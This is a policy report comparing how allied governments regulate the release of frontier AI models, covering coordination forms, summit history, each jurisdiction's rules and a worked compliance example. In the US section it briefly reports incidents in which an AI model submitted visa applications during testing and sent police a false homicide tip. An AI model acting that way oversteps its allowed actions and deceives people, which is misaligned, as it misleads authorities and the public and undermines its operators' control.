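# Coordinated and divergent frontier AI release rules among allied countries

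## Frontier AI release rules and the ways countries can coordinate them

Companies usually release a new frontier AI model in dozens of countries on the same day, but each country sets its own rules for the release. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Those users' governments are responsible for the safety of a product that a foreign company built and that foreign officials may not have tested. If every government requires its own test, the developer has to meet overlapping demands, and the governments compete for the few people who can run such tests. If no government requires one, everyone has to rely on the developer's own account of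 the model's safety.

A release rule is a legal duty, a government request or a formal commitment that sets conditions on whether, when, how or to whom a developer releases a model. Allied countries have different release rules, and each must decide which of its own to align with its partners' and which to keep unchanged.

### Frontier models and the forms of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model stops qualifying as better ones appear. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 also used a relative definition. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Legislators need a measurable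 threshold, and they have set different ones.

Developers release models in three main ways. Most often they run the model as an online service, which users reach through an app or a programming interface. The model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves) stay on servers the developer controls. Developers can also restrict the service to selected partners, such as a few security firms. Or they can publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model.

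These forms of release differ in how much control the developer keeps afterwards. The developer of an online service can add filters, watch for misuse, block a country or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, within a week of launching them, after the US government demanded that foreigners have no access to them, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Nobody could switch off a model with published weights, because the copies sit on machines that neither the developer nor any government controls. The owners of those copies can also make more and train the safeguards away. An official who wrongly allows an online service can correct the mistake the next day, but the only useful test of an open-weight model is the one before release. If even one country permits the release,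 the weights can reach all the others.

Release rules cover one stage of AI oversight. Other rules apply before release, to training, the theft of unreleased weights and a company's internal use of a model, or after it, to monitoring, incident reports and liability. Release rules therefore include a duty to hand over test results before launch, but not a duty to report an accident within some number of days. The distinction is less clear for online services, because developers keep updating them and a bad finding after launch can lead to withdrawal, which amounts to a second release decision.

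### Five forms of coordination

The forms of coordination below run from the loosest to the most binding, based on how much control over its own decisions a government gives up.

*Sharing information* is the least demanding way for governments to coordinate. A government tells its partners what it has learned about a model or an incident, and each partner decides alone what to do. The UK and the United States agreed to exchange staff and information about the risks and capabilities of models, and the UK made a similar arrangement with Canada, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Even this is harder than it sounds, because findings about a model are often commercially sensitive and sometimes bear on national security, and the institutes that hold them work under different laws. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that can request information from developers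 and punish them, while most of its counterparts get only what companies volunteer. An official who obtained a result under one country's law may not be free to share it with another country.

With *common test methods*, governments go a step further and agree on how to measure something, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws, so that scores from different laboratories are comparable. Agreeing on a method does not oblige anyone to act on the results. The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government testing bodies. Its members met in Seoul to work on a best-practice document, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

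Under *unilateral reliance*, one country uses another's evaluation without a promise that the other will do the same. Suppose Canada let developers submit a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in place of a Canadian test. AISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Canada would save the cost of testing and could end the arrangement at any time, but it would have no say in what AISI tested and no assurance that AISI would keep producing reports.

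Under *mutual recognition*, each country keeps its own rule and agrees to treat the other's evaluation or approval as good enough. Canada would accept UK evaluations, and the UK would have to accept Canadian ones. The EU and the United States do this for many inspections of medicine factories. Mutual recognition is a bigger commitment than reliance because each side has to trust the other's competence for as long as the agreement lasts, even after a change of government or a cut in the testing budget.

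*Harmonisation* means adopting the same rule in several countries. The EU's AI Act applies in all member states, so France, Germany and Italy no longer have separate regimes for general-purpose models. This is the most binding form of coordination, because no member can change the rule alone. However, it does not necessarily spare developers duplicate tests. Two countries with identical rules could each insist on running their own evaluation, and a developer would then gain less than it would from mutual recognition between two countries whose rules differ slightly.

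Some writers do not distinguish between these forms of coordination. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "regulatory interoperability" for any intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonisation as nearly synonymous. This broad usage is fine for describing a trend, but an official drafting an agreement needs finer distinctions, because promising to share a test result and promising to accept one have very different consequences when the result turns out to be wrong.

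The same report explains why closer alignment is not always better. A government that writes a new rule adds to the clutter but may improve on existing rules. Copying another country's rule avoids that clutter but entrenches whatever was copied. Entrenchment seems especially risky for frontier models. *AI Safety Institutes* warns that evaluations and safeguards that work today may fail on the next generation of models, and if all the allies had settled on one test, they would all miss the same problem.

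The usual argument for consistent rules is that differences allow *regulatory arbitrage*, which means arranging where a model is developed, released or owned so that weaker rules apply. Faveri and colleagues call this "regulatory venue shopping" and include preventing it among the purposes of consistent rules. A difference between two countries' rules creates an opportunity for arbitrage but doesn't show that it is happening, since a company may open an office abroad for the engineers or the electricity. Some rules, however, are written in a way that encourages it. Under the Seoul commitments, a company consults its "home government" about acceptable risk, and that is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so a company could change which government it consults by moving its headquarters.

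### Which countries count as like-minded

Like-minded countries are allies or close partners. For frontier AI, the term mainly covers the G7, the EU, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), South Korea and Singapore. No treaty defines the group, and its best-known forum, the G7, has no formal powers. G7 members mostly coordinate policy and exchange views, as B.T. noted.

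The participating countries also vary from one initiative to the next. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but took no part in the testing plan that ten countries and the EU backed in 2023. Kenya belongs to the Network alongside the United States and Japan, while Germany and Italy are not members in their own right. France gathered signatures for a declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, but the US government did not sign. The governments that joined France were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

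These allies disagree about whether rules on frontier models should be binding at all, which is a more basic question than membership. The EU has a regulator that can impose penalties. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued in 2023 that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability. The American position in 2026 was close to the opposite. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, arguing that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a middle line in November, when she wanted countries to exchange more on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

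France ran into this disagreement when it held the G7 presidency in 2026. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. She told the French Senate that the other six countries were ready for a joint statement, but that Washington preferred to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House representative called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays both accounts from Politico Europe. Neither speaker was neutral, but they agree that the United States declined.

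The United States did endorse the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text from the same New Delhi summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. If that is right, the whole group can use the looser forms of coordination, but only parts of it can use the tighter ones. "Like-minded" is therefore a poor guide to whether a given partner will accept a given rule, and officials have to ask each country.

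### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023–2026

The idea that governments should test frontier models together dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that until then only the companies making new models had tested them, and that governments should not leave companies to "mark their own homework" (UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). Ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers backed a plan for tests before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the plan's division of labour, which still shapes the debate. Each government would make sure that models developed in its own country were externally evaluated, working where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests". It would share the outcomes with countries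 where the developer was going to deploy the model, as far as it safely could. Those countries would remain responsible for protecting their own citizens.

Most of the developers taking part were American, so under the plan most allies would rely heavily on what the US government or the UK's new AI Safety Institute chose to share. By late April 2024, the plan had also not been fully carried out. Four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, but three had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

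At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the effort shifted to the companies' own conduct. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model came too close. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risk enough.

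That last promise is a release rule, and a strict one on paper. Its weakness is that the company both sets the thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its model stays below them. Two developers could both keep this promise and still release models that pose quite different levels of danger. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

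Governments also made commitments in Seoul. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build biological or chemical weapons (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). The Bletchley plan's backers, ten countries and the EU, also said they aimed to form an international network and make their technical methods compatible (UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The Network launched that November.

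The vocabulary then changed from safety to security. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change" (UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In December the Network also dropped "safety" from its name (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

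Testing changed less than the new names suggest. CAISI evaluates cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks under voluntary agreements, a brief that overlaps heavily with AISI's, and a narrower shared list should if anything make common tests easier. Diplomacy changed more. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also tasks CAISI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Allies need CAISI as a testing partner, but it has instructions to resist some of the rules for which they might want the tests.

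Security also became a reason to withhold models. The allies had discussed how to share test results at Bletchley. After Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were cut off in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed whether "trusted partners" could have the models. At the same G7 summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

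The Government of the Netherlands published France's November text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies that signed it agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews reported that Google and Meta did not sign and that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the front of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

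## Comparing the release rules of allied countries

Two allies can each pass an AI law and still ask very different things of the same developer. An official can bring out the differences by putting the same six questions to each country:

1. Which models does the rule cover? Many laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Others depend on what the model can do.
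2. What triggers a duty? It may be crossing a threshold, offering the model in the country or signing a commitment.
3. What must the developer do before release, and does anyone outside the company check it?
4. What must the developer report afterwards, to whom and how fast?
5. Who can stop a release or withdraw a model?
6. What is the penalty for breaking the rule?

Each answer should state the legal force of its source, because a statute, a signed promise and a press statement can contain nearly the same words. In the United States alone, a California statute, a White House statement and a set of federal guidelines all cover reporting AI incidents to the government. California's attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that breaks the statute, but the guidelines are optional and the White House has named no penalty. An official asking who can stop a release should also look outside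 AI law, since a government may be able to use export controls on a model as it would on a machine tool.

| | Models covered | Trigger | Before release | After release | Who can stop it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Models the NSA designates after a classified cyber test | Joining the voluntary framework or signing the Accord | Optional government access for up to 30 days | Incident reports, which the White House calls compulsory | Nobody under the June order, though export controls can have that effect | None announced |
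| US (California) | Over 10^26 operations | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Published safety framework and transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody under the statute | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU | General-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Crossing the threshold; offering the model in the EU | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, documentation | Serious incidents, without undue delay | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
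| UK | No legal category | None in law | Optional testing by AISI | No duty specific to models | Nobody under AI law | None |
| Japan (2025 Act) | AI in general | Government request for cooperation | No fixed step | Cooperation with government inquiries | Nobody under the Act | None |
| South Korea (Act in force January 2026) | At least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Meeting the criteria and serving Korean users | Risk assessment and mitigation | Incident-response system; results go to the science ministry | Science ministry, by ordering a violation to stop | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
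| Canada (2023 code) | Advanced generative AI | Signing the code | Risk assessment and testing | A record of incidents | Nobody under the code | None |
| Australia (2025 plan) | No frontier category | None specific to frontier models | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nobody under AI law | None specific to frontier models |

### United States

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had the technology. Officials were worried by how well such models find old flaws in important software, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses these cyber risks but not other dangers of AI.

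The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, 60 days to design a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary procedure for developers. The NSA's director can designate a model that scores above the benchmark's threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the procedure, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The law firm Cooley describes these steps in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*.

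According to Cooley's summary, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say. The partners get the model ahead of everyone else, so a participating developer could have a month with the government and then a further period with partners before the public launch. The order limits the government's access but doesn't set the total delay.

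An American developer can also decline to take part, and legally needs no federal permission to launch. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

Some observers doubt that the review is as voluntary as it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the process ran informally through June and July, and that developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. An export-control order imposed Anthropic's June shutdown, which lasted nineteen days,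 and in the same period OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. These cases don't prove that refusing the voluntary review brings retaliation, but they show developers deciding whether to volunteer that Washington can keep a model from users without a licensing law.

A more practical problem for allied officials is that they cannot read the rule. The administration finalised its framework in early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A partner government therefore may not know whether the NSA has tested a model that its citizens use. De Mooy suggests a remedy from hardware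 export controls, where the government publishes simple performance limits but keeps its detailed assessments secret. With a similar public measure for AI models, allies would at least know which ones are likely to come under review.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, is a separate set of promises. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Under it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

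- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord creates no regulatory requirement, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. It covers how a company governs itself and doesn't give the government the power to test each model or influence its launch date.

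The companies met the administration's task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that January date to review compliance. CNA (2026) carried the White House's wording. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, repeats a description of the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. "Binding" seems too strong for a promise with no stated consequence for breaking it. The deadlines are still useful because by February allies can ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met.

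The US government took a harder tone on AI incidents in October. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, and Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency task force, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes their full statement, which says, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The statement cites no statute, does not define an incident, and sets no penalty and no deadline beyond "immediately."

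Federal guidance on the same subject is explicitly voluntary. The standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI drafted them under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Careful developers will report serious incidents anyway, but a developer that prefers to keep an incident quiet could argue that the federal government only requested notification.

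US states have passed frontier AI laws in the absence of one from Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Developers can write their own frameworks, but California can seek a penalty if they break them, which makes otherwise voluntary promises enforceable.

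SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. The October statement hardly meets that condition, so developers still need to report to California separately.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law in its thresholds and its requirement to publish frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and the penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million. Illinois has its own frontier law, which developers have to check separately.

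These state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and the Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury noted in June. Another federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. A foreign official who builds an agreement around California's reports should plan for the chance that a federal law replaces them.

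### European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The basic duties, in Article 53, require a provider to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there.

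Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities rival those of the most advanced models and their failures could do harm across the EU. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission can accept a provider's argument that its model is an exception, and it can also designate a model below that threshold that has comparable abilities.

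Under Article 52, the EU requires notice unusually early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan the size of large training runs in advance, a provider may have to notify the Commission months before the model is finished.

Before release, the provider has to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It also has to protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 55 states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. It also accepts deadlines for a first report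 on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

Signing the EU code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does. Testing in the UK is also voluntary, but a company that declines a test there has no underlying duty to satisfy.

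The Commission can request documents, run its own evaluation and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that has met its obligations can still launch without waiting for approval, so it does not need a licence. The enforcement powers are only four months old, and it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use them against a popular American model.

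### United Kingdom

The UK's AISI is one of the most respected testing bodies among the allies, but no law requires anyone to use it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI is not a regulator, and the committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

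The committee listed ten gaps, including a lack of powers to halt deployment and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company decides whether its own models are safe, as under the Seoul commitments. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. These changes would move the UK from the group of allies with the loosest rules to a position stricter than the EU's in some respects.

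The government hasn't taken up that proposal in its recent announcements. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He also called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including independent checks and quick reporting of incidents. The only bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It might cover a developer that owns a data centre, but as the government describes it, the bill places no condition on releasing a model.

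A second British initiative followed on 4 December, when King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles. The ten principles came out of confidential talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, had led since September. They include prudence at the frontier and human accountability, and their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the launch text in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could do little with that sentence, because it doesn't divide the responsibility or define the harms.

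Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls them signatories. *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), from Freedom Bunker, a less established outlet that relays British press reports, says they helped draft the text and agreed to it without formally signing. Either way, the principles impose no duty, and they have no reporting requirement or means of enforcement. An official comparing release rules can therefore leave them out of the table, though they may still be useful as a public statement to quote back to a company.

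### South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia

South Korea's written rules come closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the act's decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with criteria for how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. Developers of models that meet them must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea.

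The ministry can investigate a breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A developer that skips the risk assessment faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct this. For a company that spends billions on a model, the order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine.

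Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. Under the Act, businesses should cooperate with government measures, and the government can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance. The Act sets no compute threshold and requires no testing before launch. Japan's AI safety institute publishes voluntary guidance on evaluation for developers.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since 2023, under which signatories assess risks, test their systems and record incidents. It also has an AI safety institute, CAISI, which has the same initials as the American centre.

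Australia decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and to set up its own safety institute. Consumer, privacy and criminal law apply to frontier models there, as they do in the other six jurisdictions. These laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened and don't specify what a developer must do before launch.

### One model in seven jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. This is thirty times the EU's threshold and three times California's and South Korea's. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wants to offer it online everywhere on Tuesday 15 December 2026. It has signed the White House Accord and the EU code, and it has a testing agreement with AISI. It owes the following:

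- To the US federal government, nothing compulsory before launch. If the company volunteers, the NSA will probably designate the model, given its cyber skills. Should the government use its full 30 days and trusted partners then have the model for two weeks, the company would have to hand it over by 1 November. Under the Accord it should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, two weeks after the launch. The White House expects immediate reports of any incident.
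- To California, a safety framework already on its website and a transparency report no later than 15 December. New York's incident-reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, so it would apply to this model from its third week on the market.
- To the EU, notification within two weeks of learning that the training run would pass 10^25 operations, which was probably before the run began. By 15 December the company needs a representative in the EU, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary, and a completed evaluation with measures to reduce the risks. Under the code it also sends the AI Office a model report.
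- To the UK, nothing in law. AISI can test the model before launch under its agreement, at a time that suits both sides.
- To South Korea, a risk assessment and an incident-response system if the model meets the criteria beyond compute, with results for the science ministry. The company also has to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, and if it is large enough it needs a local representative.
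- To Japan, cooperation if the government asks for it, with no date attached.
- To Canada, nothing unless the company has signed the 2023 code.
- To Australia, nothing specific to frontier models.

The EU would require the most paperwork from the company, and the American review would be the hardest to schedule because nobody has published how it works. Neither process gives a government a formal veto before 15 December. If the NSA found on 10 December that the model could hack into power stations, the NSA could ask for a delay, and the administration might use export controls if the company refused. AISI could only report its concern to the company and to ministers. The Commission could open an enforcement case, but probably not before 15 December.

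Suppose that thieves copy the model's weights in January and nobody is hurt. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen weights only when the theft results in death or injury, so the company might not have to report it to the state. The White House would presumably want to know at once, but its October statement leaves unclear whether a theft from a developer is an "incident involving" a model. The UK, Canada and Australia could first learn of the theft from news reports, even though copies of the model would threaten them just as much.

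Such gaps are common beyond the seven. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The assessment did not measure how well these arrangements work, so reporting may be worse in practice than this figure suggests.

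### Differences of substance and of form

Some of the differences in the example are mostly paperwork. The model report for the AI Office in Brussels and the transparency report for California both describe the model, its risks and the outside testing, so the company could prepare much of both from one set of files. The California report is public, while the AI Office receives a fuller and partly confidential one. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days are also manageable, because a company can work to the shorter one. Japan has a law without penalties, Canada has a code and Australia has a plan, but an American developer can launch in all three countries without getting permission.

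The compute thresholds differ, but a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations exceeds all of them. If a more efficient developer reached the same cyber skills with 6 × 10^25 operations, the EU's stricter duties would still apply, but California's and South Korea's rules would no longer cover the model. The NSA could still designate it, because the NSA's benchmark measures ability. Training methods are improving, so these differences in coverage are likely to matter more each year.

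The rules also differ in the risks they cover. The American benchmark tests only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under a separate voluntary agreement. The EU's duties extend to any systemic risk, and its code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence. A clean American result would therefore address only one of the risks that the EU rules cover.

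The allies also differ in who tests models, with the most government testing found in the voluntary regimes. The EU, California and South Korea impose legal duties but rely first on the developer's own evaluation. In the EU, the Commission can also run an evaluation itself, and the EU code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. EU officials can compel answers about a model even if the AI Office has not tested it. The United States and the UK have government laboratories that can examine a model before release, but only if the company agrees. British officials may therefore have excellent test results but no power to act on them.

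The rules differ most in what happens when a company and a government disagree. The European Commission can order a model off the market and back the order with a fine large enough to matter even to a very large company. South Korea can issue an order but back it with only a token fine. The US government has no licensing power, yet it kept Anthropic's models from users for nineteen days by other means. The other four governments would have to persuade the company or ask the United States or the EU to act.

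## Deciding which rules to align

After comparing two countries' rules, an official has to decide which differences are worth removing. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives arguments for and against coordination without recommending either side. Without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, companies that relocate to avoid strict rules, and national standards that don't fit together. But coordination limits sovereignty, reduces experiments with different rules, and can require long negotiations among governments that want different things. The balance differs from one rule to the next, so an official needs to know when each argument applies.

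### Arguments for alignment

Suppose criminals in a third country use an American model to attack a Canadian hospital. Canada can prosecute them if it catches them, but only an American rule could have held back the model's release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposes a global approach, notes that governments have limited ability and willingness to control the effects of their decisions abroad, and concludes that coordination should extend as far as the harm does. Allies therefore have little reason to ask for a common rule when a harm stays within one country.

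Different rules also make companies do the same work several times. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) divides the cost into three parts: the time a company spends understanding each country's law, the expense of adapting its product, and the value a service loses when it is split into regional versions. Faveri and colleagues add that companies often don't know which outside firm to hire to check their compliance. Much of the cost is fixed, so it burdens new developers more than established ones. The cost is also lower for documents than for tests, which a company may have to repeat from the beginning.

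Finally, allies may bargain better together. According to Lancieri and colleagues, companies try to set governments against one another to weaken rules they dislike. A developer might skip a country that provides 2% of its revenue, but not a group that provides 40%. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for the EU and the UK to pool their influence in standards bodies and at summits. Joint bargaining works only if the members want the same thing. Washington opposes many foreign rules on American developers, so the allies would often be bargaining without the United States.

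### Arguments for divergence

If countries try different rules, they can learn which ones work. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes experimentalist governance, which treats the EU's AI Act as one approach among several rather than a template for the world. *Competition in AI Regulation Essential for an Emerging Industry*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, goes further and predicts that competition between voluntary standards will let the best arrangements prevail.

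Countries can learn from each other's different rules only if they can compare the results. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice, partly because incident reporting is so sparse. Developers often sell the same model everywhere, so users in a country with lax rules may get the safeguards that a stricter country required. Catastrophes are also rare enough that ten years without one under two different rules would be weak evidence of which rule was better. Countries can learn more from differences whose effects appear quickly. They could check, for example, whether a 72-hour reporting deadline produces worse reports than a 15-day one. Even then, they would need a common definition of an incident.

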